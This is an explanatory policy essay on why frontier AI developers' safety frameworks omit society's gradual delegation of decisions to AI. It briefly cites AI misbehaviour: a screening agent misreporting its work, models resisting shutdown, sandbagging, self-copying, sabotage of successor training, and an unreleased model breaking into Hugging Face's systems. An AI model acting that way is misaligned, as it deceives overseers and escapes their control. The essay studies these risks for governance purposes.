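# Why frontier AI developers' safety teams do not cover society's delegation of decisions to AI

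## What it means for a society to delegate its decisions to AI

Societal delegation is the combined effect of many people and institutions handing decisions to AI systems, rather than the effect of one person letting a chatbot plan a holiday or one firm automating its invoices. Some researchers argue that people could gradually lose much of their influence over the economy, culture and the state this way, without any AI system seizing power, a hypothesis they call gradual disempowerment. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their safety staff mostly study what a model does and how people might abuse it, and societal delegation does not fit well into either category.

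Delegation can build up one decision at a time, as it does at an imaginary furniture maker. The firm gets more job applications than its two recruiters can read, so it gives the first screening to an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own. A year later, the managers let an agent set prices because it can respond overnight to what rivals charge. Prices now change so often that the firm's buyer cannot keep up, so an agent takes over choosing suppliers too. Each step makes business sense because costs fall, the work gets done faster, and a manager can overrule any of the agents.

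By the end, though, one agent has picked the recruits whose job will be to overrule the agents. The pricing agent's forecasts feed the purchasing agent, whose contracts set the costs that the pricing agent starts from. The buyer who knew which timber yard cut corners has retired, and nobody has replaced her. The owners still have all their legal powers, but if they decide to pay more for local timber, they must act against the advice of systems whose reasoning they cannot check, and they should expect to lose money.

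Meanwhile, most of the firm's rivals, its bank, the council that grants its planning permission and the households that buy its tables may have done the same. The furniture maker can still reverse its own choice, but how much it loses by doing so depends on everyone else's choices, which it cannot reverse.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and co-authors gave the hypothesis its best-known form in 2025. In 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile from an organisation that gives careers advice, their argument has six parts, which run roughly like this:

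1. Large institutions, such as economies and governments, serve human interests tolerably well. Wars and pollution are plain exceptions, but over the long run people have grown more numerous and richer, and they live longer.
2. Institutions do this partly because they need people. Politicians need votes, firms need customers, and both need human labour and thought.
3. AI that can do the work and the thinking removes much of that need, and with it a reason for institutions to look after people.
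4. Competition punishes those who hold back. AI systems can pursue a target more ruthlessly than human staff, so organisations that rely on them win, and the targets need not match what is good for people.
5. Losses in one part of society cause losses in others. Powerful economic actors have long swayed governments, and a culture full of persuasive AI-made content could change what voters want.
6. People could end up, perhaps permanently, with little say over any of these systems. In the extreme case humanity could die out.

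At first, the people involved would not feel they were losing anything. As 80,000 Hours describes it, a financial firm's trading system beats human traders, a politician's AI advisers help win an election, and others copy them. Problems appear only later, when a board tries to change course against its AI systems' advice and the share price falls, or when officials find they no longer understand a public service well enough to change it.

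Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave an example of the competitive pressure at a conference in July 2025. According to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025), he recalled someone saying that banks risk going out of business if they don't adopt AI, because they cannot compete with a new bank that uses AI for everything. Altman was talking about a product he sells, but the anecdote still shows the form the pressure takes, because the speaker he recalled knew that AI needed new controls and thought that not adopting it was the bigger danger.

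Keeping a person in the loop may not relieve that pressure. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models in practice, argues that workers will compete against human-AI teams before they compete against AI agents working alone. The people in those teams may have a distorted view of reality or act in ways that do not fit their own values. If the teams are still faster and cheaper than unaided people, important work will drift away from human values even though a human is nominally doing it.

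All of this is a projection. Nobody has measured a society losing control of itself in this way, and 80,000 Hours say they are very uncertain how likely the various scenarios are. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that delegation alone is not disempowerment, because people may keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing a system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Disempowerment would require that a transfer of important authority to AI erode people's real ability to act, and that the realistic means of restoring that ability then disappear. Each of these steps needs its own evidence. For the furniture maker, the evidence would be whether anyone can still do the buyer's job and whether the firm could survive the months it took to hire her successor.

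### What the critics say

The most detailed direct criticism appears in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a self-described set of very rough notes. The critic accepts that people may stop earning wages but denies that this must cost them their economic power. On this view, all income will go to the human owners of capital unless AI systems earn wages, which governments can tax. The critic also argues that people with money will still decide which culture sells. The critic finds it hard to see how the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies could drift into losing control when they would have truthful AI advisers to warn them. The critic guesses that a world in which all humans lose power even though developers have solved alignment is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power among humans or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

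Defenders of the hypothesis reply that ownership protects people only if the state enforces it. In the critic's world, nearly everyone lives like a pensioner and may go hungry if their income stops, because they can't earn more by working. Defenders also doubt that people who keep formal power will keep real power. Britain still collects its taxes in the monarch's name, but the monarch has almost no say in how the government spends them. On culture, they answer that whoever produces most of it largely sets consumers' tastes. However, the example of the monarchy also counts against the hypothesis, because several kings lost their powers through revolt, and one or two were executed, rather than losing power gradually without anyone noticing.

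Much of this dispute depends on what "aligned" means. If an aligned system is one that does what its developer and user want, a world full of aligned systems could still compete its way to an outcome nobody chose. Defining an aligned system as one that serves humanity's considered interests rules out this problem. The critic uses something closer to the first, weaker meaning and remains much less worried about drift than about AI systems that seek power. But the critic also grants that market forces could disempower most people while a small elite keeps control, even if nobody in that elite plots it. This claim is narrower than the one Kulveit and co-authors make, but the result would still be a very large loss caused by societal delegation.

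Two further objections in the notes are that handing control to well-aligned AI could be a good outcome, since human rulers are often selfish and incompetent, and that a slow drift leaves time to respond, with powerful AI to help. The second objection is fair, but it assumes that somebody is watching the trend and has the power to change it.

The newest academic criticism comes from sociology and philosophy. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse and show people as onlookers. But people have resisted new technology before. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Jedlička adds that the European Union, China and the United States have such different institutions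 that a uniform worldwide slide is unlikely. Kulveit and co-authors argue that a security apparatus equipped with AI could suppress a revolt. Jedlička reports this argument but finds it weak.

Jedlička argues strongly against any forecast of a smooth decline, but his case is less reassuring. He expects serious social conflict instead, and he concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived and that today's protests are too small to stop the spread of AI. Resistance also requires a grievance, and a manager who gets better advice from an AI system and takes it a little more often each year has none, unlike a worker who loses a job to AI.

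### Harm with nobody at fault

Developers usually sort the dangers of AI by who or what is to blame. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) does so for Google DeepMind. It covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a system that matches the top one per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The paper defines misuse as harm that a user deliberately causes with an AI system against the developer's intent. For example, a manager at the furniture maker might order the screening agent to reject every applicant with a foreign surname. Misalignment is harm that the AI system knowingly causes against the developer's intent, as when the agent reports that it has read all the applications after skipping half of them. The paper treats honest mistakes separately. For example, a system that runs a power grid might overload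 a line without knowing that the line needs repair.

Structural risk is harm that arises from the way many people, organisations and AI systems interact. Shah and colleagues define it as harm that would not be prevented by changing one person's behaviour, or one system's alignment or safety controls.

The idea predates today's chatbots. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, criticised analysts of AI for looking only at the last step in a chain of causes, either the person who misused a system or the system that failed. They gave the example of the railways in 1914. On one reading of the First World War, which historians still dispute, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise. On this reading, the railways helped cause and widen the war even though they worked as intended and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe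 compared such cases to an avalanche, where it can be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set the snow moving.

Societal delegation meets their test for a structural risk. If the furniture maker gave up its agents and hired a new buyer, it would lose ground to its rivals, and the amount of delegation in the economy would hardly change. If a developer made its model perfectly obedient and honest, that would prevent a good deal of harm, but customers would also have reason to delegate more to the model because it would be safer to rely on. The combined effect can therefore grow even when every model does what its user asks and no user means any harm.

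### Who answers for the risk

A safety team at a frontier developer tests models for danger, builds safeguards and advises the company on whether to release them. In the approach that Shah and colleagues describe, staff address misuse by first identifying realistic ways an attacker could cause severe harm. They then test the model on tasks that stand in for the dangerous abilities. If it scores high enough, they monitor its use, restrict who has access, protect it from theft and train it to refuse harmful requests. Other staff, known as a red team, try to break these defences. To address misalignment, the developer tries to improve oversight of the model's training, using AI to help people judge work that they could not judge alone. As a second line of defence, it limits the model's access and monitors what it does, as it would with an untrusted employee.

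All this work concerns a model and the system around it. Shah and colleagues leave structural risks out of scope because each tends to need its own approach, and because a developer is badly placed to act when the remedy, as is often the case, lies in new norms or institutions. They do expect their work to help somewhat indirectly, since a government that wants models to follow a rule needs developers who know how to train models to follow rules. The omission does not come from ignorance of the idea, since one of the co-authors, Allan Dafoe, had called for more attention to structure in 2019.

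Risk managers would call the person missing here a risk owner. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022), which reproduces ISO 31073, the international vocabulary that goes with the ISO 31000 guidelines on managing risk, defines a risk owner as a "person or entity with the accountability and authority to manage risk". By this definition, a researcher who must report on delegation but has no authority to change a product is not a risk owner. Neither is an executive who could change the product but is not accountable for its effect on society. The vocabulary also covers only the risks that organisations face, and it defines risk by its effect on objectives. A company could therefore follow it fully and never record a loss of human influence, unless it had made human influence one of its objectives.

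Altman included this danger among three "scary categories" when an audience member at the July 2025 conference asked what kept him up at night. In the first, an enemy gets superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) before others can defend themselves, and misuses it. In the second, an AI system resists its operators' attempts to turn it off. He found the third harder to imagine but "quite scary". In it, AI systems become so embedded in society, and so much cleverer than people, that society depends on them without understanding them and veers off in a strange direction, without anyone acting out of malice.

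Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the company that sells ChatGPT, gave near-term and long-term examples of societal delegation. His near-term example was young people who tell ChatGPT everything and do whatever it advises, which felt bad and dangerous to him even if the advice was excellent. His long-term examples were a president who cannot do better than follow a model's recommendation but cannot understand it, and Altman himself handing the running of OpenAI to ChatGPT. He said each such choice might be right on its own, but by then "society has, like, collectively transitioned a significant part of decision-making" to AI.

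In the Federal Reserve transcript, Altman mentions OpenAI's and other companies' alignment work to prevent a loss of control. On the third category, he says only that OpenAI is studying young people's over-reliance and trying to understand what to do about it. He names nobody accountable for society's larger shift toward delegating decisions to AI. Google DeepMind's published approach leaves out structural risks. Statements from two companies are not enough to establish what the whole industry does, but no frontier developer appears to have made a safety team publicly accountable for the danger Altman described.

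## How developers' safety frameworks decide which risks count

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tests its models for and what it does when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. Staff usually work back from a disaster, such as a terrorist group releasing a pathogen, to the abilities a model would need to help cause it. They then set a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the company must have stronger safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, counted twelve developers with such policies and listed capability thresholds first among their shared components.

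When a developer's safety framework lists a risk, the developer tests for it, assigns reviewers and follows a rule that can delay a product. Researchers may well study other risks, but no threshold connects their findings to a release decision. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind choose which risks to list in different ways, but none of them lists society's delegation of decisions to AI.

### OpenAI's five criteria

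OpenAI is the most explicit of the three about how it chooses which risks to cover. The second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only risks of severe harm, defined as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says it set a high threshold so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that other parts of its safety work deal with lesser harms.

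A capability becomes a "Tracked Category" if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

1. Plausible: it is possible to identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm".
3. Severe: at least one plausible scenario ends in harm above the bar.
4. Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome without frontier AI, using the tools of about 2021, at the same scale, for the same cost or with the same kind of attacker.
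5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can put it right.

OpenAI tracks three capabilities on this basis: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research, including research on the system itself. Each has two thresholds. A model reaches the High threshold when it significantly increases an existing danger. For biology and chemistry, that means giving someone with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before it releases the model. A model reaches the Critical threshold when it creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI must then have safeguards even while it develops the model.

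The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from several parts of OpenAI, reviews the test results and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership makes the decision, and a board committee oversees it.

A second list, "Research Categories", covers capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not meet all the criteria. It includes nuclear and radiological weapons, long-range autonomy, sandbagging (underperforming in safety tests), and a model's ability to undermine its safeguards or to survive and copy itself without help. For each, OpenAI commits to developing the scenarios further, improving the measurements and publishing summaries where it can.

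In August 2026, OpenAI told reporters that it was rewriting the framework because its models were nearing the most serious thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company does not appear to have published a replacement by early December. The plans it set out in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cover monitoring, alignment and security during training as well as after release. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* still described the task after release as protecting against "misuse and misalignment at scale". The new framework may therefore apply earlier in a model's development without covering any more kinds of harm.

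### Societal delegation against the criteria

OpenAI puts societal delegation on neither list, apparently because its criteria apply to frontier capabilities, which are things a model can do, and delegation is something people do with a model. The pricing agent's skill at forecasting demand is a capability, but the furniture maker's habit of accepting its forecasts isn't. OpenAI could still cover delegation by naming the capability that makes it attractive, such as doing a manager's job more cheaply than the manager, and asking what risk that capability creates.

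The risk of people losing control of institutions would probably count as plausible under OpenAI's framework, which requires only that a causal path to it exist, however unlikely. Kulveit and co-authors describe such a path, starting from AI that can replace human work. Jedlička's objection that people would resist concerns how far society would go along that path, so it doesn't rule the path out. A strict reviewer could still object that the path has to end in severe harm as OpenAI defines it.

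On the plain wording, the risk isn't measurable. Suppose a test shows that a model can run a purchasing department for a month. The furniture maker could give that model to a buyer who knows the timber trade or replace her with it, and the test score would be the same. To find out how much control people have kept, someone would need to know how often managers overrule their agents, whether anyone can still do the work, and what it would cost to go back. These are all facts about customers, so testing the model before release cannot reveal them.

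OpenAI has been more flexible with AI self-improvement, though. A model reaches the High threshold if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. One sign that a model has reached the Critical threshold is that progress from one model generation to the next takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that this pace lasts for several months. Both thresholds describe what happens to an organisation when it hands work to AI. OpenAI could similarly set a threshold for a model that lets a typical firm operate without most of its managers and lose no money.

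The analogy is imperfect because OpenAI can observe its own researchers but would need its customers' help to observe their managers. Such a threshold would also measure how tempting delegation had become, which is only loosely related to how much influence people had lost. Delegation therefore still fails for lack of a good measure, though nobody has shown that one is impossible.

Whether the harm counts as severe depends heavily on the definition. A loss of influence is neither an injury nor a financial loss, and delegation might even raise a country's economic output while its people lost influence. The risk could still meet OpenAI's threshold in its most extreme form, human extinction. It might also meet the threshold if AI replaced so much paid work that workers lost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. But an economist could call that a transfer to the owners of capital, and OpenAI's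 definition doesn't specify whether a transfer is damage. The definition does not count the central case, in which people are alive and well fed but have little say over how their society runs.

Here too, OpenAI was more lenient with self-improvement. It justified tracking that capability partly on the grounds that a rapid acceleration "could have hard-to-predict severely harmful consequences". If a company can track one risk without saying exactly what damage it would cause, it could in principle do the same for another.

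Delegation to AI fairly easily meets the "net new" criterion. People have always handed decisions to civil servants and brokers, and handed some to credit-scoring software long before 2021. Dictators without AI have also taken away whole populations' say over government. But OpenAI counts an outcome as new if its scale or cost is new. In 2021, no firm could buy a substitute for most of its office staff, and no dictator could rule without human soldiers and clerks.

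Because the harm would build up over years, it has to qualify as irremediable. One firm can undo its choice by hiring a new buyer, but an entire economy might not be able to if the skills have gone and any firm or country that changes course falls behind. Sienicki and Sienicki would want separate evidence that people had lost the means of recovery, and at present there is none. OpenAI judges an outcome "once realized", so a harm that is easy to reverse at first but impossible to reverse later could qualify. Even then, a company could reasonably decide that a slow harm can wait until faster ones are under control.

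OpenAI tracks a capability only if it meets all five criteria, so failing on measurement is enough to keep delegation off the main list. Delegation could still go on the research list, which OpenAI created partly for risks that it cannot yet measure rigorously. The nearest entry there is long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions without human direction. Businesses pay for much the same ability when they hand a department over to an agent. But OpenAI defines the category by whether the actions would be enough for a severe attack, such as a cyberattack, so its research covers what a criminal or a rogue model could do with this ability, not what happens when millions of ordinary customers use it as intended.

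### How persuasion left the framework and came back

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, partly because it thought that society had to supply the remedy. Persuasion was the danger that models could become very good at changing what people believe. OpenAI wrote that many of the challenges "require solutions at a systemic or societal level". It added that the framework was for risks that met its definition of severe harm and that persuasion did not fit the criteria.

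OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post that announced the change, lists several places where the work went: the company's Model Spec (its public document on how its models should behave), restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse, including covert influence operations. In the framework itself, OpenAI said it would keep studying how models persuade people and form relationships with them. It also pointed to its seat on the steering committee of C2PA, an industry body that works on tracing where digital content comes from, and to its support for bills on the same subject in Florida and California.

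Some of these measures can do more than a pre-release test. An investigator can find an influence campaign that no laboratory test would have predicted, and a law can bind companies that OpenAI doesn't control. But after the removal, no persuasiveness threshold could delay a model's release. The case for remedies "at a systemic or societal level" is even stronger for societal delegation, so the same reasoning would leave it to the same kinds of measures or to none at all.

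Zvi Mowshowitz criticized the change at the time in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objecting that the new version applies only to specific, named and measurable dangers. He thought OpenAI had dropped persuasion because it saw the problem as mundane and reversible, and he doubted the problem would stay that way. He also regretted the loss of "unknown unknowns", which the first version had treated as a separate category of threat. He wrote that OpenAI now deals with such threats by revising the framework once they become known. Societal delegation shows a further weakness in that approach, because the framework still omits it even though Sam Altman has described the danger in public.

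Persuasion failed OpenAI's own criteria in 2025 but was back on one of the company's lists of risks by 2026, most likely because regulators expected it to be there. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company meets its legal obligations, including California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. It covers "harmful manipulation", which includes election interference, alongside cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory. It sets levels of danger for the other three risks but not for manipulation, which it prefers to monitor after release rather than test for beforehand.

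This document adds little coverage of delegation. Its threshold is much lower than the Preparedness Framework's, since it includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage, but the deaths or damage must come from "a single incident". A slow transfer of decisions to AI has no such incident. This is only one example in OpenAI's definition, which also includes other foreseeable risks of severe harm, but the four categories are not much broader. One of them, "loss of control", means that people can't reliably direct, change or shut down a model. If people could switch off their agents but depended on them too much to do so, OpenAI would have no loss of control to report.

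Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported that Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its safety framework five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own. A company representative told Axios about a new set of evaluations that involved human participants. Two leading developers thus considered much the same danger in the same year and disagreed about whether it belonged in a safety framework. Their criteria leave room for judgement, and a developer that wants to measure a social effect can run studies with people. However, Google's category covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour on a large scale, and delegation can spread without any misuse.

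### The failure that OpenAI names but does not track

OpenAI's general account of its safety work, *How we think about safety and alignment*, is broader than its framework. It divides the failures OpenAI expects from AI into human misuse, misaligned AI and societal disruption. OpenAI uses "societal disruption" to mean rapid change that could have bad effects on the world or on individuals. Its examples are greater inequality and social tension, shifts in a society's dominant values and norms, and authoritarian states pulling ahead of democracies by making better use of AI. OpenAI says the risks in each group range from mild ones to an "irrecoverable loss of human thriving".

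The Preparedness Framework clearly covers the first two kinds of failure. Its weapons and hacking categories deal mainly with misuse, and several of its research categories concern models that deceive people or escape human control. OpenAI also describes separate safeguards against malicious users and misaligned models. The framework has no category or safeguard for societal disruption. Societal delegation would fit best under societal disruption, because it could shift values and norms without a malicious user or a misaligned model.

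OpenAI says it treats disruption differently because societies will have to find democratic ways of deciding about the trade-offs, and because many solutions will need coordination and shared responsibility. This is fair, since few people would want OpenAI to decide by itself how much a country's courts or schools should rely on AI. But a society can only decide if it knows what is happening, and OpenAI has information about how people use ChatGPT that no parliament has. OpenAI could leave the decision to society and still have a duty to measure and report.

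OpenAI also says that it mitigates each risk "according to its impact and how much we can affect it today". How much OpenAI can affect a risk works like a sixth criterion, and it may explain which risks the framework covers better than the other five do. A developer can make a model refuse to help with a pathogen, but it has far less power over a bank's decision to stop training junior analysts, and it has a commercial reason not to interfere.

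In practice, OpenAI handles part of societal disruption as public policy. Its June policy agenda (OpenAI, 2026) puts "Workforce and economic transition" under "AI resilience in a changing world", while the "Safety" section covers frontier models and young users. A policy approach makes sense if the remedy is a law or a training scheme, but the staff who know most about AI's economic effects may then not be the ones who advise on whether to release a model.

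### Anthropic's broad definition and narrow thresholds

Anthropic starts from a much wider idea of harm. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, addresses catastrophic risks, the company's term for the worst harms that advanced AI could do. Its examples are threats to humanity's existence and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". The company says it uses the term in its plain sense, and it sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage. If people lost most of their influence over their economies and governments, that would easily fit the definition.

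The policy's thresholds are much narrower than its definition. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. One applies when AI significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use known weapons, and the other when it can replace the scarce specialists needed to develop new ones. A third covers misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings. The fourth covers AI that could fully automate or dramatically speed up research in fields where fast progress might threaten international security or upset the balance of power.

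Reliance on AI is one criterion in Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems, which covers systems that are "highly relied on", have extensive access to sensitive assets, and have at least a moderate ability to act independently and deceive people. Such a system could carry out sabotage that irreversibly makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this risk to matter first inside AI companies, where a model might interfere with the training of its successors, and perhaps later in governments.

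Heavy reliance on AI therefore counts because it gives a disloyal system an opportunity to cause harm. A finance ministry, for example, might let a model draft its budgets for ten years, until no official remembers how to write one. If the model might plausibly sabotage the country's finances on a catastrophic scale, Anthropic's recommendations call for a strong argument that it will not. That argument is easy to make when the model is honest, loyal and good at budgets, but the policy does nothing more to help officials who can no longer check the model's work.

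Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has the same emphasis. Its argument about high-stakes settings depends on whether models have strong covert abilities, how much harm their known misalignment could do, and whether the company's precautions would contain the remaining risk. The company also judges that, for some kinds of misalignment, catastrophic harm is less likely to come from customers' use than from use inside Anthropic. That may well be right about sabotage, since a model used inside the company is closer to the development of its successors. For societal delegation, customers would matter far more, because they run the banks, ministries and furniture makers.

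The threshold for automated research comes closest to measuring delegation. A model would cross it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the company takes to mean within a factor of five. Anthropic would also consider the threshold crossed if AI progress had accelerated dramatically, probably because of automation. It warns that by then AI systems might be doing much of the analysis behind its risk assessments. This closely resembles Altman's fear that leaders will depend on advice they cannot check. But Anthropic's stated reason for caution is that the systems might manipulate the evidence, and here too it raises no concern about dependence on honest systems.

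Anthropic says that its Usage Policy, which sets rules for customers, and its societal impacts research, which studies how AI affects people and institutions, "address other concerns" that the scaling policy leaves out. The company wants the scaling policy to focus on its most central measures against the catastrophic risks it prioritises most. This division is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own definition of catastrophic risk, because gradual disempowerment would meet that definition and still fall among the "other concerns". Usage rules can stop a customer from doing something harmful, but they have little effect on a harm that appears only when millions of customers do something permitted.

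Nothing in the policy prevents Anthropic from going further. In each Risk Report, the company must explain how it chose which catastrophic risks to assess, and the scenarios behind its thresholds are only the minimum. It also revises the policy often, with five versions in the first seven months of 2026. The changes after the February rewrite mostly concerned the thresholds for weapons and AI research and how Anthropic reports and reviews risks. Another framework, on the pace of AI development, is due by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). But a company could slow its research considerably while its customers kept handing over decisions as quickly as before.

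### Google DeepMind's missing threshold for structural risk

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind named the problem most precisely, but their April 2025 paper put structural risks out of scope. The paper is a research agenda, so it does not bind the company's decisions about releases. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) guides those decisions, and its scope has nearly the same limit.

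Under this framework, staff look for the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm. They then define a "Critical Capability Level" as the minimum abilities a model would need to follow such a path. Google DeepMind has set these levels for three kinds of misuse: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It has also set them for machine-learning research (research that improves AI itself), which it groups with misalignment. In version 3.1 it added a lower tier, "Tracked Capability Levels", for significant risks that could appear before the severe ones.

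Looking for a minimum set of abilities makes sense when an attacker lacks only one thing needed to cause a disaster. If a terrorist lacks a virologist's knowledge, the danger rises sharply once a model can supply it. The risk from societal delegation doesn't jump in this way. The agent that screens job applications at the furniture maker may be fairly simple, and how much it adds to the combined effect depends on how many other employers use one. A mediocre model that everybody relies on could displace more human judgement than a brilliant one that only a few laboratories can afford.

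The framework includes structural risks only as one of the ways automated AI research could lead to severe harm. Google DeepMind says its levels for such research are meant to identify abilities that could "reduce society's overall ability to manage AI risks". This is close to the worry about delegation. If a country's regulators came to depend on AI systems to assess which AI systems were safe, society's ability to manage the risks would fall. But no model would need to have reached any of the levels, because this dependence would not have sped up AI research.

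If a model reaches none of the levels, Google DeepMind considers its risk acceptable for further development and release, reasoning that the model should lack the abilities to contribute much to a significant or severe risk. That is reasonable for pathogens and hacking, but it means a model can pass without anyone having checked for risks that don't depend on reaching a level. The company does say that Google's other responsibility practices address risks outside the framework, and that it continues to look for new areas of severe risk.

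### The case for a narrow framework

Developers have a strong reply to this criticism, which is that a short list of precise thresholds can change what a company does. OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 supports them. The company had early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for hacking, and another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI paused one type of training for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It also expanded its monitoring, which it estimates takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* declared that Astra had reached the threshold, the first of the company's models to do so.

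The break-in would probably have forced some of these changes even without the threshold. But OpenAI's staff had written down in advance which ability would worry them and what they would owe the public if they found it. A general promise to protect human influence seems unlikely to delay an expensive training run. Narrow frameworks have also had effects beyond the companies that wrote them. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, they served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

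Anthropic's trouble with its threshold for automated research further supports the defence. The company revised the wording in April 2026 and again in July, and conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". One problem was how to interpret steady AI progress that would have slowed without AI's help. Anthropic (2026) had already written in February, under the earlier version of the policy, that ruling out that a new model had reached such a threshold took more subjective judgement than it would like. A threshold for lost human influence would be vaguer still, and a company in a hurry to release a model could argue that the model had not reached it.

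It is also unclear what a company would do once a model had crossed such a threshold. When OpenAI pauses over the risk of hacking, its engineers can use the time to build stronger safeguards, but they would have no obvious safeguard to build during a pause over delegation. Customers could meanwhile buy a similar model from a competitor.

These are good reasons to keep societal delegation out of the rules that decide whether a model can be released, but weaker reasons to leave it out of a framework altogether. Anthropic kept its awkward threshold despite trouble with the wording, because it thought the danger was too important to ignore. Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that it designed its framework to address risks in proportion to their severity, and a permanent loss of human influence, even if unlikely, would be among the most severe outcomes anyone has proposed.

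A company can also study a risk before it is ready to set a threshold. OpenAI keeps a research list for this purpose, which includes nuclear weapons even though the company says it cannot fully study them outside classified settings. Adding societal delegation to the list would commit OpenAI to working out the scenario, looking for better measures and publishing what it could, without having to change its thresholds for pathogens and hacking.

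## What testing and training a single model can do about delegation

Even if OpenAI put societal delegation on its research list, its staff would still have trouble studying it because they examine one model at a time. A developer trains a model, tests it, adds safeguards until the results are good enough, releases it and starts on the next. This routine suits dangers already present when a model is released, such as the ability to plan a cyberattack. Delegation grows between releases and across customers, so anyone working on a release has few chances to notice it.

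### Where delegation could show up in a release

A new model might handle claims for welfare benefits better than the last one did. The developer's safety staff would first test its capabilities and compare the scores with the company's thresholds. They could add a batch of benefit claims to the tests, but a high score would not measure how much work a benefits office had already handed over to AI.

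Staff also test behaviour by sending the model a large set of prompts and having people or other models grade the answers for honesty, flattery, dangerous advice and so on. Such tests could catch a model that discourages claimants from getting a second opinion, but they are fallible. In 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users. But even a sound answer to a caseworker's question gets the same grade whether ten offices or ten thousand depend on the model.

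A red team then tries to make the model misbehave, so it finds nothing wrong when an office uses the model as intended. If any test goes badly, engineers retrain the model, block some requests or restrict access, and test again. With delegation, the concern would be a model that does the job well, so the obvious fix would be to make it worse at the job.

The people who decide whether to release a model usually want to know how much danger it adds. If they compare it with its predecessor or with products already on sale, the baseline moves every few months, and whatever customers handed to the last model has become normal by the next review. OpenAI avoids this problem by comparing with the tools of 2021, but only for the dangers it tracks.

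Developers are most likely to notice the trend toward delegation by monitoring use after release. Investigators mostly search the traffic for crime or for a model out of control, but the same records could also show a growing volume of claims work. A developer might see that an office sent 5,000 claims in a month, but not how many other claims the staff decided themselves or whether anyone read the model's answers before the letters went out.

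### Ten safe releases

In an example with invented numbers, a benefits office decides 100,000 claims a year. Each caseworker can decide 1,000, so the office starts with 100 caseworkers, who get 8 per cent of their decisions wrong.

A developer then releases ten models. After each release, the office lets AI decide another 5 per cent of all claims without human review. It moves all its automated claims to the newest model and does not replace the caseworkers it no longer needs. The first model gets 6 per cent of its decisions wrong, and the error rate falls by half a percentage point with each later model.

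| After release | Claims decided without human review | Model's error rate | Wrong decisions a year, whole office | Caseworkers left | Growth in staff needed to take every claim back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 8,000 | 100 | 0% |
| 1 | 5% | 6% | 7,900 | 95 | 5% |
| 5 | 25% | 4% | 7,000 | 75 | 33% |
| 10 | 50% | 1.5% | 4,750 | 50 | 100% |

Every release passes. Each model makes fewer mistakes than the people whose work it takes over, and the office as a whole makes fewer mistakes each time. Even a reviewer who limited delegation to ten percentage points per release would have approved all ten models, and half the office's decisions would still have moved from people to AI. A limit on the running total would have worked better. With a ceiling of 30 per cent, for instance, the seventh release would have failed.

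Each release automates the same number of claims, but each is harder to undo than the last. If AI decides a share *s* of the claims, the remaining staff must grow by *s*/(1 − *s*) to take them all back. The first release adds about 5 percentage points to the required increase, and the tenth adds about 18. At 90 per cent automation, the office would have to recruit nine caseworkers for every one it still had, and the existing caseworkers would have to train the new recruits.

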